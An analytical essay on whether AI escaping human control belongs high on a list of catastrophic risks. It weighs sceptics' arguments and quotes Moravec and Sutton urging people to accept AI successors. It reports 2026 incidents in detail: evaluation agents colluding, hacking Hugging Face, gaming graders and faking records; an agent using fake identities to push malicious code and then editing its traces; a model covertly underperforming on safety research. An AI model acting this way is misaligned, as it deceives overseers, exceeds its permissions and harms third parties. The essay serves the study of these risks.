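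If Brooks was right, a compiler could safely leave rogue AI off any list for this century. Wolpert's 50 years supports much less, since it runs out in the early 2060s and leaves nearly four decades before 2100. Wolpert himself thought it reasonable to be concerned about robots that could design better robots. A distant danger may also need early preparation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of antibiotic resistance, which people now wish earlier generations had done more to prevent. (The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent.)

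By December 2026 the premise no longer held. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and it would be odd to say that this took no creative intelligence. Even the best-known sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepted that agents had become much more capable. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They complained that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they agreed that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone on some tasks for very long periods.

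Progress had also surprised the optimists about AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors all expected that AI systems would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later.

Sceptics can still say that no existing machine could overpower humanity, but this is now a claim about the next few years, and they need a reason to expect that progress will stop short of such a machine or that people will stay in charge.

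### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in the same 2015 Edge collection as Rees, thought people who fear a takeover imagine the machine as a dominant male. He described intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, which is separate from wanting something. The two go together in people because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers design machines, so he saw no reason to expect the same combination in them.

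Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the evolutionary part of this argument in a 2019 essay. They wrote that some animals evolved a drive to dominate because they live in groups where rank helps them survive and breed, and that intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, interviewed alongside Wolpert by the Cambridge University Department of Engineering, added that people personify almost everything, including clouds, and that their fear of robots may have more to do with their fear of one another than with robots.

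Pinker starts from almost the same premise as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He concludes that an intelligent machine need not want power, while Bostrom concludes that it need not want what is good for people. Both conclusions follow from the premise. They disagree about Omohundro's drives, which could lead even a machine built to make paperclips to resist shutdown and gather metal without wanting power.

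LeCun answered this point in an online exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2019. Russell's standard example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, and so has a reason to stop anybody from switching it off. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He thought only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that a competent designer could add more safeguards when the machine misbehaved. If all else failed, he argued, people could build a second machine to defeat the first. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker had similarly objected that the disaster story needs designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and a machine that can master physics but misunderstands a simple request.

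These are good answers to the paperclip story as people usually tell it. They work less well for trained systems, because the makers can't just insert a safeguard and know that the system has adopted it. A system could also be dangerous without misunderstanding what its makers want, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what a law is for and still look for a way round it.

Both sides of the debate can find support in an incident from July 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* also attributes the break-in to agents aggressively pursuing a test objective.

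Nothing in these accounts suggests a desire to dominate, so Pinker and LeCun may well be right about machine psychology, but the agents broke in anyway. LeCun's point about the coffee also partly holds, because an agent seeking a better grade has no obvious use for the world's steel, and the incident is not evidence that it would try to seize any. His confidence in safeguards looks weaker, given that a leading company failed to keep its own agents inside a test. The absence of ambition removes one cause of rogue behaviour but not the one Omohundro described, so it is a weak reason to rank the risk low.

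### Fixing the faults along the way

Brooks also made an argument that doesn't depend on when the machines arrive. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, he argued that a malevolent superintelligence would not appear suddenly. Less intelligent and less hostile machines would come first, and before those, machines that were bad-tempered or annoying. People would notice and change both the machines and the world around them as they went along.

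In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in commercial use, a system has to do well at unimportant jobs before an organisation trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

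They support this with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. When a car hits somebody, everyone can see which company made it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators were slow to act. So people correct faults well when they can see the harm and trace it to a product.

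They may also have to suffer the harm before they can correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition. Hospitals survived this failure and learned from it, but Yudkowsky objects that nobody may get to learn from the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI.

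A system might also behave well only because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, which investigators cannot do with a person suspected of fraud, and can use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit.

The record so far partly supports Brooks. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the agents in the 2026 incidents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their activity, and that the public reacted fiercely. This looks like Brooks's stage of annoying machines. However, people know only about the incidents they have discovered, so these cases don't rule out agents that hid their activity successfully.

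The market couldn't filter out the agents either, because they broke out during evaluation, before customers could reject them. People may also notice a fault without fixing it properly. AI Futures Project gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X in the summer of 2025. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

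### Institutions that keep control

A machine with bad goals still needs power to do much damage. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think people can stop capability from turning into power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think this is hopeless, so they focus on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that approach and prefer familiar precautions. An organisation can give a system access only to what it needs for the task, audit it, make its actions reversible and install automatic circuit breakers, like those that financial markets adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010.

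They also expect organisations to have time for this, because new technologies spread slowly. Electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

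AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the group thinks most of this use bypassed the hospitals. AI companies, whose own use matters most if AI is to improve itself, face hardly any delay.

The argument from slow adoption is about jobs and growth. Kapoor and Narayanan made this clear in May 2026, when they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an escaped agent.

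The case for a low ranking therefore depends on control. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthrough. AI Futures Project agrees that such control can work for machines of roughly human ability and may provide valuable time. For much more capable machines, it thinks espionage is the better comparison. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that its own staff may be working for the enemy.

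Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will become much stronger than people in the ways that matter. They compare AI with people who use AI, and predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, a confined system could not easily persuade people to release it. Their critics see no reason why ability should stop at the level humans happen to have reached. They liken the argument to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest person runs at that speed.

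#### Leaving it blank

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also contains a reason for leaving rogue AI unranked. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until more measurements settled the matter early in 2025. They argue that a forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different because more observation is unlikely to resolve it. They offer no probability for rogue AI and think that nobody's figure has a sound basis. A compiler who agreed with them would leave the entry blank rather than enter a small number.

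AI Futures Project responds that forecasters of nuclear war are guessing too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. AI Futures Project also points to early 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for.

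A risk that may be zero can still be large on average. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90% chance that misalignment could never cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it could, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 50%. That person should put the overall risk at 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. The distinction between a known risk and one that may be zero is useful for deciding what research to do, but it doesn't justify treating an unknown risk as zero.

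#### What changed by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have been unusually willing to say what would prove them wrong. In the Asterisk statement, they accepted that the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, companies built and deployed "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed with the *AI 2027* team that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

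After the Hugging Face incident, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position. They said they had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to using it widely. They had also been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. A year earlier they had said that controlling increasingly capable agents did not seem particularly hard. They now said it "is not a solved problem", though they thought known methods would have prevented the break-in.

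Their economic argument has held up better. In May 2026 they could still point to average US economic growth and unemployment below 5%. In a later note, Narayanan observed that many companies still needed software engineers even though AI was writing nearly all their code. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, and thinks this will give them enough chances to oversee AI. But he warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, could disrupt this arrangement.

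Ranking rogue AI low on these grounds now depends on companies using precautions that at least one of them neglected, and on people staying involved in the research that those companies are trying to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if governments and companies invest in it. That is a respectable reason to rank rogue AI below dangers that nobody knows how to reduce, but a poor one for ranking it last regardless of what anyone does.

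### Heirs instead of conquerors

Moravec had no objection to a takeover. When Smith asked whether he had qualms about work that might exterminate his own species, Moravec said it was no different from children deciding that they don't need their parents. He thought people should "gracefully" bow out.

He reasoned that people are already 99.9% cultural, because the human genome contains a few billion bits of information while libraries contain trillions. By this count, robots that took over the culture would inherit nearly all of what makes up humanity. The arithmetic is right (three billion is 0.1% of three trillion), but a bit count is a strange measure of what matters, because the small biological share includes whatever allows people to feel pain or enjoy a book. He also thought a purely biological humanity would sooner or later meet a biological disaster it couldn't survive.

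Marvin Minsky argued in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the Earth, but they would be our children. Powell reported that Minsky hoped people would move their minds into machines, in which case the heirs would include the people themselves. This is easier to accept than Moravec's version, at least for anyone who believes a copied mind is the same person.

The most prominent recent defender of AI succession is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 podcast interview he argued that no single authority can make humanity act together, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He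 concluded that digital or augmented successors are inevitable, and that people can choose to regard them as offspring and be proud of them.

Sutton's four steps may support the prediction, but they don't show that people should welcome the outcome. Death is inevitable too, and people still object to being killed. Humanity has no common authority today, as Sutton points out, but a treaty could change that.

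The economist Robin Hanson has offered a better defence, which is that values change between generations anyway. A medieval peasant might be horrified by modern beliefs, but few people think that makes the modern world a catastrophe. If we accept that much change in our biological descendants, it seems arbitrary to condemn it in artificial ones.

A person who accepts such arguments can think a takeover very likely and not fear it. In this invented example, harm runs from 0 for no loss to 100 for the worst possible loss:

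| View | Chance that machines replace people | Harm if they do | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and welcome | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely and terrible | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Likely, and terrible only if the machines feel nothing (a 50% chance) | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Likely and terrible | 90% | 100 | 90 |

The enthusiast in the top row and the sceptic below would both put rogue AI near the bottom of a list ordered by expected harm, though they agree on little else. The enthusiast would put it near the top of a list ordered by likelihood.

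John Leslie's view was close to the one in the third row. He told Smith that machines were more likely to take over with people's approval than against their wishes. He thought this would be fine if the machines were conscious, but they probably would not be fully conscious, and "that would be a disaster". Bostrom later compared such a future, with many technical marvels but nobody to experience them, to a Disneyland without children.

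Nobody knows how to tell which future it would be. Ian Pearson, a futurologist at British Telecom, told Smith that the company had tried to investigate whether the world's telephone network might become conscious, but gave up because no one knew what makes a thing conscious. A machine's ability to prove theorems doesn't show whether it is conscious either.

Conscious successors could still have worthless or cruel aims. Hanson's comparison with later generations assumes that the successors inherit a good deal from us and change it gradually, and a rogue AI might do neither. Even Moravec hoped for a stable system of machines that policed itself and supported people "in some style for a while at least", with some wild machines outside it. Someone who shares that hope could still rank rogue AI near the top, as the thing most likely to prevent it from being realised.

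Another objection is that the more than eight billion people alive now have not agreed to make way for anyone. Parents usually choose to have children, and the children don't normally take the house while their parents still live in it. Moravec replied that he had decided the outcome was inevitable, but his decision can't bind everyone else. A slow succession, in which people freely chose machine bodies or had fewer children, would largely meet this objection, but a takeover would not.

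A violent succession would cross the billion-death threshold no matter how admirable the successors were, but a peaceful one, in which people had fewer and fewer children until none were left, would not.

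## Whether AI systems act against their operators' wishes

According to a February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could cause a loss of control only if three conditions were met together. The systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, such as planning far ahead, hacking or deceiving their supervisors. They would need a tendency to use those abilities in ways nobody wanted. They would also have to work in a setting that gave them the chance, such as one with open internet access and little supervision.

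Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without help. An agent could then reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so testers might miss a dangerous ability.

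Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. People on different sides worked on the same report, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor as a writer.

Most of the evidence from the next ten months concerns the second factor, the tendency to act against people's wishes.

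### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. By one estimate, 30–40% of the programs have a weakness that can't be used to reach the data, which the test's developers did not intend.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives these figures. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation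 Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

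The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which ones are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. But most of the others probably never came across the board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. That figure is biased upward, because agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

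The agents wanted a passing grade. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted to learn about the program that would score them, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared computers or login details more generally. The agents believed the scoring program would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the data by a forbidden route, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) notes that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked for every task, so they could have got full marks without attacking anybody.

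Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system and ask for access, because it thought this was probably unwanted contact or social engineering. The agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A more typical agent wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did so.

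The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 records, about 7%, contain faked output, though every example the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the scoring program and rarely about deceiving people.

The attack ended partly by luck. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same time, probably because of an unrelated outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of them detected that it had lost access and wrote that it would wait. Hugging Face says in Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) that the agents reached only a limited set of customers' assets.

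Agents had used other message boards like this one during training since May. OpenAI wiped one on 6 July, the day before it restarted the tests, but within a day of the restart new agents had built another. They had either come up with the idea independently or learned it in training. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July, after the attack, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change test settings and fetch private grading code.

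OpenAI defined the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though copies of that model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In the version on METR's site, they say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

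### Deceiving a stranger

Later that month, an agent made a sustained attempt to deceive real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

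| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. An agent also left public notes for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

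AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It allowed internet access, switched off the developers' hacking filters, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed for a proper solution. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

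An agent that thinks it is in a game might attack a fictional person without being willing to harm a real one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In a post on the same work, AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

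These results make the game explanation much less convincing but don't rule it out. The replays affected no real people, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right, even if its reasoning was poor. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also noted more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

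Four other incidents involving Claude models, which Anthropic found in its own records, were more excusable. An outside firm had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one case in which the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website, and Claude broke into the website instead. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded it, according to the news site Forkast. Anthropic considered the July cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is a fair description of a model acting on false information from its operators but would not fit the agent that invented colleagues to win over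 a stranger.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records found no further case as bad as these four. That is about one incident in 120 million records, though most of the records probably gave Claude no chance to reach a real system. Anthropic had earlier searched roughly 141,000 records where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000, but missed the records containing the fourth.

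### Poor work without notice

The agents in these incidents tried too hard to complete their tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported the opposite fault in its GPT-6 Astra model, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. It did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

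The model lowered its own score, so pressure to score well can't explain this. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, so it objects mainly to the concealment. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

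Earlier tests had been more reassuring. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, although it had cheated in many cases. OpenAI found almost no gap in GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though AISI had tested only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the test. But Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way.

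Covert poor work therefore seems to be a new problem that only some models have. It may matter more than one would expect from the six percentage points, because developers rely on safety research to find and correct such faults, and they increasingly use AI to do that research.

### Cheating and seeking power

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 25 scenarios. These are the rates for five of the models:

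| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last model cheated almost 80 times as often as the first. Google made both Gemini models, and their rates differ nearly eightfold, so the way a company builds its systems evidently doesn't make a high rate unavoidable. Even at the lowest rate, that of GPT-6.2 Astra, somebody who ran 1,000 such tasks a day would get about eight cases of cheating a day.

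Cheating on a task differs from seeking power. An agent cheats when it gets credit in a way the person who set the task would reject, for example by altering the test that checks its code. Once it has the credit, it has no reason to continue. An agent seeks power when it gathers money, access or influence that would be useful for many aims, and tries to keep them. The early argument about rogue AI is mainly about seeking power. A system could cheat in half its runs without pursuing anything that outlasted the task, and a system that did seek power would have a good reason not to cheat where somebody might notice.

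The ranking is a reason not to treat cheating as a measure of the danger that the early argument describes. If it were one, the most capable models should cheat the most, because they can plan furthest ahead. In Gray Swan's tests, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the line that cheated least, secretly did poor work on safety research.

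Cheating and seeking power can overlap, because power becomes useful for cheating when a task is hard enough. At Hugging Face, two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought computers or login details that might be useful later, and by 13 July agents had acquired administrator rights over the software store they were using to communicate. This is close to the resource gathering that Omohundro predicted, although these agents were only trying to get a passing grade.

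### A warning or a product of the test

Some people think these incidents show that the early argument was right. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Nobody had told the agents to collect login details, falsify records or invent colleagues. They did so because it helped them reach a goal, as writers had predicted by reasoning alone long before such systems existed.

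On this view, the incidents are also too widespread to blame on one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities following an international meeting in Singapore. They describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of a loss of control.

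The early prediction that machines would have a reason to avoid being switched off doesn't fit perfectly, because some agents at Hugging Face deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One with a large budget left wrote that its own prospects were probably already near zero, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This doesn't support the idea of a survival instinct, but it is compatible with Omohundro's reasoning, in which survival is valuable only as far as it serves the goal. It is more surprising that the agents helped one another at all. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which might explain it. People who plan to use some AI systems to watch others can't assume that the systems won't side with each other.

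Others attribute the incidents to the test conditions. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no hacking filters. The tests asked for hacking, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI itself called the main model at Hugging Face highly persistent. The agents did little lasting damage, and people stopped them. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, and in August it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

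Open internet access and missing filters gave the agents their opportunity, the third factor on Bengio and colleagues' list, but don't explain why the agents made the attempt. Filters block what a model tries to do, so removing them mainly lets testers see what the model would have tried. Pressure from impossible tasks is a better explanation, and probably explains most of what happened at Hugging Face. It explains less of the AISI incident, where some agents had a legitimate solution available, and none of GPT-6 Astra's poor work.

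The agents were stopped, but this is only limited reassurance. OpenAI did not know the attack was happening, and most of the agents disappeared for a reason that investigators could not identify. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might have written code that the maintainer accepted.

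These systems pursued aims that their operators had not intended, but the operators could shut them down and retrain them, so none was a rogue AI in the full sense. The incidents look like deviations, the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues proposed.

The incidents also bear on the February 2026 judgement that AI systems lacked the abilities for anything worse. At that time, agents could reliably do some half-hour tasks. Five months later, their successors kept up a joint project for four days, with coordinators, assignments and shared tools. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since the project had many failures. The successors misread one another's messages, drew confident conclusions from very little data and could not get back into Hugging Face once it had locked them out. Their abilities had grown a great deal but still fell well short of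 what they would need to escape control for good.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions. If hard tasks and loose limits cause the behaviour, it should become rare when agents have solvable tasks and clear limits, and it should stop when the task ends. If the agents have acquired lasting aims of their own, the same aim should appear without prompting in unrelated tasks, continue from one to the next and persist even when it lowers the agent's score.

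An experimenter could give an agent a series of easy, unrelated tasks and leave login details where it would come across them, although no task required them. An agent that only wanted to finish its work would have no reason to take them. If it copied them, hid the copy and used it several tasks later to prevent somebody from shutting it down, task pressure would be a very poor explanation. The main cases of 2026 meet only some of these conditions:

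| Case | Did anyone ask for it? | How long did it last? | Did it extend across different tasks? | Did it cost the agent marks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | About four days, with similar conduct before and after | Many tasks, all from one test | Sometimes, when agents took risks to help others |
| AISI's exercise | No | 25 to 28 July | One type of exercise | No |
| GPT-6 Astra's poor work | No | OpenAI saw the gap grow during training | Yes, a range of safety research tasks | Yes |

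GPT-6 Astra comes closest. Its conduct varied with the purpose of the task, and it gave up marks as a result. But as far as OpenAI could tell, the model was avoiding work it had ethical doubts about, and doing a job badly doesn't give a system more power. The result shows that a model can covertly act on something other than its operators' instructions. It would have been stronger evidence for the early argument if the model had also tried to protect that tendency from retraining.

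The Hugging Face investigation could not settle the matter because the agreement with OpenAI left out the most relevant questions: whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had called for investigations of this kind soon after the break-in became public, asking what "motives" lay behind such incidents and where they came from.

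Even a well-designed experiment could wrongly suggest that a model is safe, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it believes it is in a simulation. Developers could also search records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, for a single aim that recurs across unrelated jobs.

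## Whether a loss of control could kill a billion people

Even if a later, more capable agent escaped its operators for good, the escape alone would not kill anybody. Scribner thinks AI would still have to improve greatly at abilities such as hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. These abilities would help an agent get free and stay free, but an agent could have all of them and do nothing worse than use electricity that someone else pays for.

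A billion people is about one in eight of everyone alive today, and more than ten times the number who died in the Second World War. A rogue AI would need much more than freedom from human control to kill that many.

### What mass death would require

First, an escaped system would have to keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) says it would depend on data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and autonomous robots. Gruetzemacher thinks it would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them alone might keep it going in one region. People still run most of this infrastructure, so the system would need their cooperation until machines could replace them, though they might not know what they were helping. The agent in AISI's exercise invented several people to win over one software maintainer, who still refused its code.

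The system would also need a means of killing on a huge scale. The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023) argues that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this depends largely on whether people choose to give it executive control. This was more reassuring in 2023 than it is now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator rights that nobody had meant to give them. But those rights were over a software store, which is very different from control of weapons.

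Finally, the system would have to survive the human response. Gruetzemacher describes three levels of response to a hostile AI. At the mildest, people watch it more closely and isolate the affected machines. At the next, they shut down networks and deny it computing power. At the most severe, they switch off electricity and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Even that only contains the system, which may have left dormant copies on other devices, so people have to eliminate it before they turn everything back on.

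The response to a rogue AI could kill a great many people, even if the AI itself killed hardly anyone. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could wreck supply chains, and that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions. The Oxford survey of 2008 asked about the total killed by superintelligent AI, and respondents had to decide whether to count such deaths.

Like Carlsmith's premises, these requirements are linked, so multiplying separate guesses would give too low a probability. A system that could persuade thousands of people to work for it would also find it easier to get weapons and survive a counterattack.

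### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, studied the question in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of the danger and of attempts to put a probability on it. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

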